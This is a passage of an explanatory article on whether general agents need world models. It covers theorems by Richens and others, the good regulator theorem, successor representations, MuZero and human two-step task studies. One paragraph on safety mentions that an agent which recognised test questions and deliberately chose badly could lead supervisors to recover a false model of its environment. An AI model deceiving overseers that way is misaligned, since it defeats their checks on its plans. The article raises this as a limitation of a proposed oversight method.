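Cifuentes proved that it can't, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed to exclude agents that flip a coin. Exactly one of the two door bets will come true, so a coin picks the winning side half the time. No agent can do better than win every time, so the coin-flipper's failure rate is at most one half on every such goal, even though it knows nothing about the door. Below that limit, the agent must lean towards the better bet whenever the odds are sufficiently uneven. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. With 100 pushes and δ = 0.2, the largest possible error for the sticky door is about 0.08,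 compared with 0.05.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choices, and replaces competence at every goal with a low average failure rate over a set of test goals. The argument starts from a simple relation:

failure rate = (chance of making the wrong bet) × (share of the best success rate lost by making it)

At r = 6, the better bet succeeds 65% of the time and the worse one 35%, so choosing the worse bet gives up (0.65 − 0.35)/0.65 = 46% of the achievable success. An agent with a failure rate of no more than 0.05 on this goal can therefore choose the worse bet at most 11% of the time. When the odds are nearly even, the worse bet succeeds almost as often as the better one, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of what the agent knows. Nayebi shows that when the average failure rate over all the bets is low, an observer can still recover a transition function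 with a small average error. This result fits the experiment in the 20-state environment better than the original theorem does, since those agents failed completely at some goals but did well on most.

### Hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent can see the true state of its environment, and left open what would follow if it couldn't. Cifuentes proved that an observer can still recover the transition probabilities under partial observability. This sounds impossible because it seems to require the agent to know the chances of moving between states that it can't tell apart.

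If the robot is blind, it can move at random after its first turn. It has no deadline, so it will eventually push the door ten times by accident, and it might achieve the goal without ever finding out. Only the first turn requires knowledge. To choose that turn, the robot still has to know how likely the door is to open.

Cifuentes points out that this result depends on goals that refer to the true states. If the goals referred only to the robot's observations, and every state looked the same to it, the robot could act optimally without any information about the transitions. Rewarding speed might also break the proof, because moving at random would no longer be the best policy.

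Nayebi therefore uses goals about observations. A test consists of a series of actions and a question about what the agent will observe, such as "if you go forward twice, will you see a red door?" The agent bets yes or no. If its average failure rate is low, it must usually bet correctly when the odds are clearly uneven, so it needs some way to predict its future observations.

Simple yes-or-no bets don't reveal the probabilities behind them, because a perfect agent bets yes whether the chance of a red door is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the same bets are always best. An observer can instead estimate the probability by having the agent choose between a bet on the red door and a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds, the observer can recover a perfect agent's probability to within 0.05.

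Hidden states also make memory necessary. For example, the corridors on two floors of a building might look identical, but the door at the end is unlocked 75% of the time on the first floor and 25% on the second. A robot that can't remember which stairs it climbed has to bet the same way on both floors. If it always bets that the door is unlocked, it does as well as possible on the first floor but succeeds only a third as often as it could on the second. Its average success rate is then one third below the best possible, and betting at random gives the same result. A robot that does better must remember something that distinguishes the floors.

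If the corridors differed only in a way that didn't matter to any goal, the robot could forget which was which and still perform just as well. Nayebi emphasises that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals don't require.

### How little one goal reveals

Many reinforcement learning agents train on a single reward function, so they aren't general in the sense the theorem requires. Harwood and colleagues calculated exactly how much the best policy for one reward function reveals about the environment.

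Harwood and colleagues treat a policy as a list that gives one action for each state. With five actions and 20 states, there are 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) lists. The researchers prove that each list is the best policy in the same share of all possible environments. If one list is best in an environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of a second list wherever the two differ makes the second list best, because it now does everything the first one did. The swap also works in reverse, so neither list can be best in a larger share of environments.

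Someone who learns which list is best can therefore rule out all but one in 95 trillion environments. In bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, the information gained is

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions) = 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits

Knowing the best policy gives only a small part of the information needed to describe the environment. Each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 possible next states. Their probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves 19 free to vary, so the environment has 1,900 free parameters. Knowing the best policy is equivalent to knowing the answers to 46 yes-or-no questions about those parameters.

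The result is the same for every reward function that depends only on the state, unless it rewards all states equally. The result assumes that the observer starts with no reason to favour one environment over another, and that the agent is perfect, can see the true state, and has no memory or randomness. The agent's choices must reveal the 46 bits, but the agent could know far more, as a planner with a complete model would.

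This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, because a goal-conditioned agent contains a different policy for each goal and each policy adds information. Together, the two results support the earlier point that a world model matters more to a robot with many jobs than to one with a single job.

### Earlier attempts to prove that control requires a model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. They argued that a regulator can do this well only if it is itself a model of the system. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, more than 1,700 works have cited their paper, but people still debate whether it shows what Conant and Ashby claimed.

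Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't show that a good regulator needs a world model. On their reading, Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby then treat the list of responses as a model of the system. But the response could be the same in every state. For example, if constant heating were the best policy for a room, a heater stuck on would count as a model of the room.

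Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. They show that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having one, but this model may exist only in the observer's description. Richens and colleagues explain that classic theorems in decision theory have a similar limitation. Those theorems let an observer assign beliefs and preferences to an agent whose choices are consistent, and possibly even to a policy that acts purely at random. Such beliefs need not match the environment at all, whereas the probabilities recovered from a competent agent must be close to the real ones.

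John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) proposed a repair based on limited memory. If everything a regulator has learned must pass through an information bottleneck, the best regulator may have to build a model. If someone could take only one page of notes about a city and found out afterwards which errands to run, directions for a single errand would probably be useless, so the best page would look something like a map. As in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a model is worth having because there are many possible goals.

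Wentworth has also posed a harder problem, called the agent-like structure problem. Solving it would mean proving that any system that can reliably steer distant parts of the world into a narrow range of outcomes very probably contains a world model and a search process as separate parts. Harwood and colleagues describe the question of whether good performance requires a world model as one part of this problem.

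None of these theorems solves Wentworth's problem. Wentworth does not count a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had a model, or one that assumes an environment with no hidden states. Richens and colleagues use only the agent's choices in their proof, and the knowledge behind those choices could be spread so widely through a network, and mixed so thoroughly with its means of choosing, that nobody could identify any part as the model. An explicit world model would make the structure obvious, but the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce one.

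### What an agent must know about causes

In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem, that any agent able to adapt to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model describes which events cause others, as well as which tend to follow others.

Richens and colleagues combined the two results and found that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose that pressing a button on a machine starts a motor and lights a lamp at once. A robot that knows how likely each combination is after each action can plan for any goal involving the machine, without knowing whether the motor's circuit powers the lamp or the lamp's circuit powers the motor. But it needs to know this to predict whether the motor will still run after someone removes the lamp. A robot can therefore plan perfectly for every goal in one factory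 and fail in another where someone has altered the machines.

The recovered model does have some causal content. Nayebi shows that, if an agent's actions count as interventions in its environment, the model describes what would happen if the agent took each action. It generally doesn't describe what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot's model predicts that pushing a door works 70% of the time and pulling it works 40% of the time. These probabilities don't determine whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed, since that depends on whether the same fault stops both.

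### The claim that there is no model-free path

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". In their view, this removes a main motivation for model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. They also see it as a challenge to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour is possible without a world model. In the conference summary *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues add that researchers should focus on learning good world models.

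Whether this follows depends on what "model-free" means. If it describes an agent with no predictive knowledge, the theorem rules out such a general agent in any environment that meets the assumptions. But in reinforcement learning the term usually describes a way of learning. The theorem allows a goal-conditioned policy to become general through training directly on reward, but implies that the finished policy would contain an implicit world model.

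The theorem weakens one argument against explicit models, that learning a model is unnecessary work because acting well is easier than predicting. A sufficiently general agent has to acquire the knowledge in such a model anyway, and Richens and colleagues infer that an agent's generality is limited by how learnable its environment is. But the theorem doesn't show that engineers will get that knowledge more efficiently by building a separate predictor. Evidence for that has to come from practical comparisons, such as the experiments in which planners with learned models needed less experience than model-free methods.

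Richens and colleagues also use the theorem to explain how agents might acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. An agent that practises a limited set of simple goals may have to learn a world model to do well at them. In principle, that model contains enough information to work out a good policy for any other goal in the same environment. They suggest that something similar could have happened in evolution. An animal that must find its way at the first attempt, because a mistake could kill it, would need a world model even if it lived alone in a stable habitat. Both suggestions need a further argument, since an agent may have the right information but no means of applying it to a new goal.

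The theorem may also be useful for safety. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on an accurate model of the agent's environment, which people could use to check a plan before the agent carries it out. But a capable agent might come to understand its environment better than its supervisors do. Richens and colleagues reply that the supervisors could extract a model from the agent itself, and that this model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long-term goals, which is also when mistakes could be most serious. The idea is promising, but nobody can list every state of a real environment, and Richens and colleagues say that scalable methods are still needed. The model might also leave out rare accidents, which are often what a safety check is for. The guarantee applies only to an agent that tries to achieve the goals it receives. If an agent recognised the test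 questions and deliberately chose badly, its supervisors could recover a false model.

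## The view that model-based and model-free are the ends of a range

An agent can learn by a model-free method and still choose in a model-based way, or the reverse, so calling the whole agent "model-free" can mislead. Some researchers argue that much of what brains and machines do fits neither label. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, for example, argues for a continuum from habitual to controlled processing.

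Zhu makes a similar point about machines, using a basic rule of probability. Multiplying a policy's probability for an action by a world model's probability for what follows gives the probability of the two together:

P(action, next observation) = P(action) × P(next observation | action)

Every term also depends on the task and on what the agent has observed. A network that learns the combined probability can serve as a policy or as a world model, depending on which part engineers use. Zhu concludes that policies and world models both rely, to varying degrees, on knowledge of the world.

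### Model-free training, model-based choice

A Dreamer agent learns with a world model but doesn't consult it when acting. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, produced the opposite combination. They used a recurrent neural network, whose activity carries over from step to step and so acts as a memory. At each step the network received an observation, its last action and its last reward. A model-free method adjusted the network's connections over a long series of related problems, such as choosing between two slot machines whose odds differed each time.

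The researchers then froze the connections and gave the network new problems, and it still learned. With a new pair of slot machines, it tried both and gradually settled on the better one. Because the connections could no longer change, this learning must have taken place in the network's activity. Model-free training had therefore produced a second learning method inside the network, with a learning rate orders of magnitude higher than the training's.

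The second method also behaved differently from the one that created it. On the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to tell model-based from model-free choices, the frozen network's choices followed the model-based pattern. In one trained network, a model-based algorithm's prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's prediction errors, while a model-free algorithm's accounted for almost none. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had already reported a similar effect.

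Wang and colleagues suggest that the brain may work this way, with dopamine signals training the prefrontal cortex by a model-free rule and the prefrontal cortex then making model-based choices. If so, disrupting dopamine signals during early training should interfere with the development of model-based choice.

An agent can imitate the model-based pattern on the two-step task without looking ahead, simply by working out which of the task's few hidden conditions currently holds and keeping separate stored values for each. The researchers therefore gave a network a harder test, in which it moved between 32 places with a fixed layout. In each round they rearranged the rewards and told the network their new locations. The network had five steps to process this information and five moves to collect rewards. It did almost as well as possible with arrangements it had never met in training. There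 were over a billion possible arrangements, too many for it to have practised them all.

The layout never changed, so the test doesn't show whether the network could have handled a blocked route. Good performance also doesn't show how the network found its answers, so other researchers have looked for plans inside networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

The table compares this network with three agents from earlier sections:

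| Agent | Did it learn by predicting next states? | Does it look ahead when choosing? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Dreamer | Yes | No |
| V-JEPA 2's robot planner | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues' network | No | Apparently |

### A stored forecast of future states

Even an agent's way of choosing can fall between the two types. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, a stored forecast of how often the agent will visit each state in future. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, define it as

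M(s,s') = expected total of γᵗ over all future visits to s', starting from s

where t is the number of steps until each visit. A visit two steps ahead therefore counts as γ². To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry in the forecast by the reward available there and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s') R(s'), or V = MR for short

Suppose someone at home can take the north tram or the south tram. The north tram goes to North Station, where a bus leaves for a harbour café with coffee worth 10. The south tram goes to South Station, where a bus leaves for a park café with coffee worth 6. Each café is two steps after the tram, so with γ = 0.9 its entry in the forecast is 0.9² = 0.81. The north tram is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the south tram 0.81 × 6 = 4.86.

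If the person hears that the harbour coffee is now worthless, they change R and the value of the north tram immediately falls to 0. Now suppose instead that the coffee stays the same but the two buses swap routes. A friend drives the person to each station, and they find out where the buses go by riding them. This corrects the forecasts for the two stations. But the forecasts for the trams are separate entries, and nothing has changed them:

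| Situation | Value of north tram | Value of south tram | Choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.1 | 4.86 | North | North |
| Harbour coffee becomes worthless | 0 | 4.86 | South | South |
| Buses swap routes | 8.1 | 4.86 | North | South |

A model-based traveller has stored each step separately, so they can combine "the south tram goes to South Station" with "the bus from there now goes to the harbour" and switch trams. Someone relying on the stored forecast goes north and ends up in the park. Further trips north would lower the north tram's value towards 4.86 but never below it. Unless this person occasionally tries the south tram, they will never discover that it is now the better choice.

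Russek and colleagues found the same contrast in simulated mazes. An agent with a successor representation first explored a maze at random, then repeatedly started at one location and learned that it held a reward. When the agent next started from the entrance, it took the shortest path to the reward. But when a barrier blocked a familiar path and the agent learned about the barrier only from right beside it, the agent still headed toward the barrier when it started from the entrance.

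This weakens some of the best evidence that animals plan step by step. Tolman and Honzik's rats and the rats that pressed less for a devalued food were responding to the kind of reward change that a stored forecast can handle. But some early evidence suggests that animals can also take a sensible detour, so Russek and colleagues doubt that the basic successor representation explains everything that looks model-based. They propose that the brain might recompute the forecast from a one-step model when it has to choose, or revise it between choices by replaying past experience, much as Dyna revises stored values.

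A stored forecast also falls between model-based and model-free methods in the computation and memory it needs. Choosing takes one weighted sum per option instead of a tree search. In the earlier example with 1,000 states and four actions, the forecast has a million entries, far more than the table of stored values but a quarter as many as the full table of transition probabilities.

An agent can learn the forecast with a rule much like Q-learning:

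M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s',·) − M(s,·)]

Here M(s,·) is the whole row of forecasts for state s, and 1ₛ adds one visit to s. The error in the brackets is about which states the agent visits, not how much reward it gets. The method for learning M is therefore close to model-free, but M itself is a kind of long-run transition model, as Russek and colleagues point out. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such methods "multi-step model-based" and notes that the field has no agreed name for them.

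### Islands and boats

Researchers have tested people on both kinds of change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a design in which participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each leading to a different reward. They watch the sequences again from the second picture on, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. They then choose between the two opening pictures, which they haven't seen since the change. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people have had difficulty when the transitions change, as they would if they relied on a stored forecast.

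That test gives only one informative choice after a long period of training. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, devised a game that repeatedly measures reliance on a stored forecast. The 100 participants each played 200 rounds. In a round, the participant chose one of two islands and then one of its two boats, which either paid out treasure or didn't. Separately, one of the four boats, picked at random, visited the participant's home island and paid out with its usual probability.

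During these visits, participants learned about a boat without choosing an island, so a model-free learner would have no basis for revising the value of the boat's island. Yet people were more likely to go to that island next if the visiting boat had given a reward. They must have used some knowledge of which boats could be found at which island.

A planner and a stored forecast use this knowledge differently. The planner values an island by its better boat, because that is the one it would choose. The forecast gives each boat a weight that depends on how often the person has chosen it in the past. From time to time, the experimenters rearranged the chances of a payout. Some changes left the better boat on each island the same, and others didn't. The table shows an example of each for someone who used to choose boats A2 and B2 every time and has learned the new chances:

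| | At first | Better boats stay the same | Better boats change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A1 | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Boat A2 | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Boat B1 | 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Boat B2 | 0.675 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Planner's choice | Island A | Island B | Island B |
| Forecast's choice | Island A | Island B | Island A |

In the last column, the forecast leads to the wrong island because it still gives all the weight to A2 and B2. The person has new information about the rewards, but would need to change their later choice to benefit from it.

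Participants mixed the two strategies. On a scale from 0 for pure planning to 1 for pure reliance on the forecast, the average person scored 0.60 after changes that kept the better boats the same and 0.34 after changes that didn't. People relied less on the forecast when their own future choices had become less predictable. The estimates showed this pattern for 93 of the 100 participants, but they aren't independent, because the statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. Model-free learning also made a smaller contribution, which didn't change reliably between the two conditions.

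The mixture could come from a single adjustable system. Kahn and Daw fitted the same choices with a theory called linear reinforcement learning, in which one calculation has an adjustable setting, λ. When λ is high, the calculation relies on the stored forecast. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches full planning, but the calculation requires larger and more precise numbers, which might take the brain more time or neural activity. In this theory, people move along a range between the two as circumstances change. Kahn and Daw didn't design the experiment to distinguish one adjustable system from two competing ones, and they acknowledge that some other model might explain the choices as well or better.

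### Predicting only what affects the choice

A model can also fall short of a full simulator by leaving things out. The program MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a model that never had to predict what the board would look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that MuZero compresses the current situation into a latent state, predicts the next latent state and reward for each action it considers, and estimates a value and a policy from each latent state. Training corrects the predicted rewards, values and actions but, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, sets no target for the predicted next latent state.

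*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) calls this model implicit. But engineers built it as a separate part to make predictions, so it is an explicit world model, though it may resemble the environment very little.

The idea behind such models is value equivalence, which means that a model is good enough if it gives the right values for the policies and purposes that matter. Suppose café A is open with a queue on 30% of mornings, open without a queue on 50%, and closed on 20%. A faulty model has it open with a queue on 80% of mornings and closed on 20%. The coffee is worth 10 to someone who doesn't mind queuing, and only 4 after a queue to someone in a hurry:

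| Person | Value of A using the true probabilities | Value of A using the faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind queuing | 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| In a hurry | 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.2 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |

For the patient person, the faulty model works as well as the true one. The person in a hurry should go to A rather than café B, whose coffee is worth 6, but would choose B if they relied on the faulty model. In this example, only the true probabilities give both people the right value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states the general rule that fewer models are adequate as the set of policies and values grows, until only the true one remains. An agent with few purposes can therefore manage with a much simpler model than one with many.

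According to He and colleagues, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) established a formal connection between this principle and a simplified version of MuZero's training. But training meant to produce value equivalence may not achieve it. He and colleagues examined MuZero agents trained on two simple control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards accurately a step or two ahead, but their errors grew over longer predictions, even when the agent followed its usual policy, and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later.

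This limits what planning can achieve. If the model doesn't assign a high value to a better policy, searching the model more thoroughly won't find it. MuZero partly avoids the problem by searching mainly among actions its policy already favours. At each point in the search, it explores the action with the highest

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the current estimate of the action's value, π(a) is the probability the policy gives it, N is the number of futures already simulated from that point, and N(a) is how many of them began with that action. The constant c is about 1.25. After 16 simulations, an untried action with a policy probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 2.5, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.05.

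He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same probability, and estimated the value of distant states by simulating random play in the model. In Cart Pole, the search still worked somewhat, but much less well than one using the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the policy's guidance, searching the model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

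MuZero looks ahead, but its model is reliable mainly for behaviour close to what it already does. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mostly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies. They tested only three deterministic environments, and the result may not apply to programs that add other training signals to MuZero's.

### Models limited to useful actions

A partial model can leave out whole actions. A robot arm gains little by predicting what happens when it closes its gripper on empty air. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the model to affordances, which are actions likely to have their intended result in the current state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is beside the block but not when the block is across the room.

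Their first theorem adapts the argument of Richens and colleagues, and Richens is a co-author. If an agent is good at achieving long sequences of goals using the actions available to it as affordances, an observer can recover a model of what those actions do, but not necessarily of what other actions do. As in the original theorem, the recovered model is more accurate when the goal depth is greater. This partly answers the objection that the original theorem required competence at actions nobody would want a robot to take, because a household robot could meet the new theorem's conditions without being able to predict what happens when it drops plates.

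The restriction also reduces the computation needed for planning. If a task requires one particular sequence of six actions, a robot choosing from 40 actions has about 4.1 billion possible sequences to search, while one choosing from five useful actions has 15,625. If the shortlist omits an action the task requires, however, the search can never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small probability of being tried, and prove that a version which adjusts this probability automatically needs only modestly more attempts than the best fixed setting.

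They tested partial models with a simulated arm that had to move blocks close together. A large language model predicted the result of each move. In the partial version, it first listed the moves that seemed possible:

| Number of blocks | Average reward with the full model | Average reward with the partial model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 | −0.84 | 0.21 |

The partial model did better, but each average comes from only four runs, and the runs with seven blocks varied widely. People also had to describe the robot's basic abilities in the language model's instructions. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, planning failed badly when the list of possible actions was wrong. An agent with a partial model therefore needs to know where its model applies as well as what the model predicts.

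### What the old division still predicts

The best reason to keep the labels "model-based" and "model-free", despite these intermediate cases, is that they predict which changes an agent can adapt to without new experience of the choice it faces. Russek and colleagues emphasise that this is a difference in kind, not in learning speed. No learning rate lets a model-free café customer switch before the first bad visit. Similarly, Russek and colleagues found no settings that allowed the basic successor representation to pass the detour test.

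The table applies this test to an agent that learns about a change somewhere further along its route and then has to choose at the start:

| What the agent stores | Reward changes, but the best later choices stay the same | Route changes | Reward changes, and a different later choice becomes best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of actions | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation | Adapts | Fails | Can fail |
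| One-step model, with a full search | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |

The two ends of the range are clearly defined, and the successor representation has its own pattern of successes and failures. An experiment that changes only the reward and leaves the best later choices unchanged can't distinguish the bottom two rows. A devaluation test of that kind therefore isn't enough to show that an animal is model-based. The table applies only when the agent has no time to retrain. Dyna stores values, but it can adapt like an agent in the bottom row if it can practise on enough generated steps before it has to choose.

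The right design for a robot depends on which changes it will face. A stored forecast may be enough if its owner keeps asking for different things from the same cupboards. But if people keep moving the cupboards, the robot needs a model it can correct one step at a time.

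## Do people plan with a model when tested?

A devaluation experiment tests each rat on only one change in an outcome's value. Psychologists studying planning in people wanted a test that the same person could take hundreds of times. They usually use the two-step task, a simple game in which model-based and model-free choosers should react differently to the same reward. Much of what researchers believe about human planning and habit comes from this game, but they disagree about how to interpret its results.

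### A reward after a rare turn

Suppose someone boards the bus to the beach, but a road closure diverts it to the lake, where they have a wonderful day. If they repeat what led to the good day, they will take the beach bus again, but if they use what they know about where the buses normally go, they will take the lake bus.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, built this situation into a game. On each trial, a person first chose between two symbols, A and B. Each symbol led to its own pair of options 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time. The person then chose one option from the pair and either won money or didn't. The chance of winning with each of the four options drifted slowly, so there was always something new to learn, but the 70% and 30% probabilities never changed.

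Suppose A usually leads to a green pair and B to a pink pair. A person estimates that the better option in each pair pays out 50% of the time and the worse one 30%, which makes A and B equally good. The person chooses A and then takes the better option in whichever pair appears. With a learning rate of 0.2, the two kinds of chooser would value A and B as follows:

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free values | Model-free choice next | Model-based values | Model-based choice next |
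|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green pair (usual), reward | A 0.60, B 0.50 | A | A 0.57, B 0.53 | A |
| Green pair (usual), no reward | A 0.40, B 0.50 | B | A 0.43, B 0.47 | B |
| Pink pair (rare), reward | A 0.60, B 0.50 | A | A 0.53, B 0.57 | B |
| Pink pair (rare), no reward | A 0.40, B 0.50 | B | A 0.47, B 0.43 | A |

After a reward, the model-free chooser raises its stored value of A from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, whichever pair the reward came from. A model-based chooser raises its estimate for the rewarded option to 0.6, then recalculates the values of A and B from the pairs they lead to. If the reward came from the pink pair, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the model-based chooser now favours B, even though the reward followed a choice of A.

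Researchers therefore look at how often people repeat their first choice. For a simple model-free chooser, this depends only on whether the last trial brought a reward, while for a model-based chooser it depends on the combination of reward and transition.

### Signs of both strategies

Daw and colleagues had 17 people play 201 trials each. On average, participants repeated their first-stage choice more often after a reward, as a model-free chooser would. But a reward had less of this effect when it followed a rare transition, which suggests that they were also using the 70% and 30% transition probabilities. Fourteen of the 17 showed the model-free effect, ten showed the model-based effect, and seven showed both.

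The researchers then fitted a formula that gives each first choice a weighted average of its two values:

value = w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value)

The weight w is 1 for a planner and 0 for a model-free chooser. The median person put 39% of the weight on the model-based value and 61% on the model-free one. In the example, someone with these weights would prefer A by 0.045 after a reward from the pink pair and by 0.077 after a reward from the green pair. This mixture explained people's choices better than either method alone, although people varied. Daw and colleagues estimated that the full mixture best described 48% of people and that purely model-free learning best described 18%.

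They also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rises and falls with reward prediction errors. In this study, it reflected both model-free and model-based values, and the model-based part was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. Many neuroscientists had assumed that these errors came from a separate model-free system, in which case the activity would not have reflected the structure of the game, even in people who used it to choose. Daw and colleagues concluded that the two methods may be more closely integrated in the brain than the standard account allowed.

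### Model-free choosers that look like planners

The scoring method assumes that only a planner would treat a reward differently after a rare transition. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) tested this assumption in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* by simulating agents whose decision methods they already knew.

One study used both the original task and a simpler one of the kind that suits animals. In the simpler task, each first choice leads to its usual second stage 80% of the time, and each second stage has only one option. One second stage gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, until the two rates swap. A model-free chooser appeared to be partly model-based in this version.

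The error came from what the chooser already preferred before each trial. Suppose it picks A and B equally often. It will have picked the better first option in 80% of the trials where a reward follows a usual transition, but in only 20% of those where a reward follows a rare one. This is because the better option's rare transitions lead to the stage that seldom gives a reward. A chooser that has picked the better option usually has a strong preference for it from earlier trials and will probably pick it again. It therefore repeats its choice more often after usual rewards than after rare ones, even though it has no model of the transitions. Akam and colleagues confirmed that adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat better choices can correct this error.

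The correction doesn't work on a chooser that treats the last result as a cue. Such a chooser could learn from reward alone to pick A after a win from the green pair or a loss from the pink pair, and B after a loss from green or a win from pink. These are the same as the model-based choices in the table above, but the chooser never predicts where A or B will lead. Another simulated chooser had a stored response for whichever second stage was currently giving better rewards, a shortcut that Wang and colleagues later had to rule out for their network.

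Both of these choosers win more often than a simple model-free one in the simpler task, so an animal that trains for long enough has a reason to choose as they do. They cast less doubt on the 2011 results, because Akam and colleagues accept that people told the task's structure in advance do use model-based strategies, and because a person who plays 201 trials has little time to learn a set of cues by trial and error.

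### Planners with the wrong model

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found the opposite error by accident. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an article about their research, they recall that an early experiment produced negative effects of reward, which neither method could explain. They decided the players must have misunderstood the game. When they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave rare transitions physical causes, all evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

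Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that earlier researchers had mistaken wrong models for the absence of a model. Feher da Silva and Hare's 2018 poster, which presents an early version of the work under the same title as the article, compares their results with older ones. The larger of the older groups comes from Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, who repeated the original task online:

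| Version of the task | Median model-based weight | Range for the middle half of people |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues, 17 people | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues, 206 people | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| New instructions, story about magic carpets | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| New instructions, story about spaceships | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

The difference is large, but the figures come from separate experiments whose groups may have differed in other ways, and the two new groups had only 45 people combined. Kool and colleagues had also put their task inside a story, so a story alone doesn't seem to be enough. It may also need to explain why rare transitions happen.

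Feher da Silva and Hare simulated pure planners with wrong models of the task to show how such models could mislead researchers. Some planners treated one of the first symbols as unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed it. Others learned much more from usual transitions than from rare ones, as a person might if they dismissed rare transitions as flukes. The usual analysis classified both kinds as partly model-free.

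The example with the green and pink pairs shows why. For a planner with a learning rate of 0.2, a reward makes A better than B by 0.04 after a usual transition and worse by 0.04 after a rare one. The two effects cancel, so reward does not make the planner more likely to repeat A overall. Now suppose the learning rate is 0.8 after usual transitions and still 0.2 after rare ones, as in the simulation. A reward from the green pair raises that option's estimate to 0.9, which makes A better than B by 0.16. A reward from the pink pair still makes A worse by only 0.04. Reward now seems to encourage repetition overall, which researchers would read as a sign of model-free learning, even though the planner plans on every trial.

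The spaceship version of the new experiments also produced some direct evidence, because its opening choice could appear as different pictures with the same meaning. A reward had a similar effect whether the next trial showed the same pictures or different ones. A model-free learner stores a value for each picture, so a reward should change only the value of the picture that was chosen. The small effect of reward that remained in this version therefore looks more like the product of a mistaken model than of model-free learning.

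Later work partly supports Feher da Silva and Hare. Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the experiment in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*. Better instructions again made people's choices more model-based, but reward still had a clear effect. This effect grew when it was easier to link a particular picture with a particular response. A false belief about the game wouldn't obviously depend on how easily people could make that link, so some of the apparently model-free behaviour may be a real form of habit.

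### Before and after an explanation

People who plan well after a good explanation might plan less when they have to discover the rules themselves. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave people a simplified two-step task with almost no instructions. Four circles appeared on a screen. Choosing the upper or lower circle lit up the left or right one, and pressing the lit circle sometimes produced a coin. Nobody told the players that each first choice lit up its usual side 80% of the time, or that one side was generally more likely to produce a coin.

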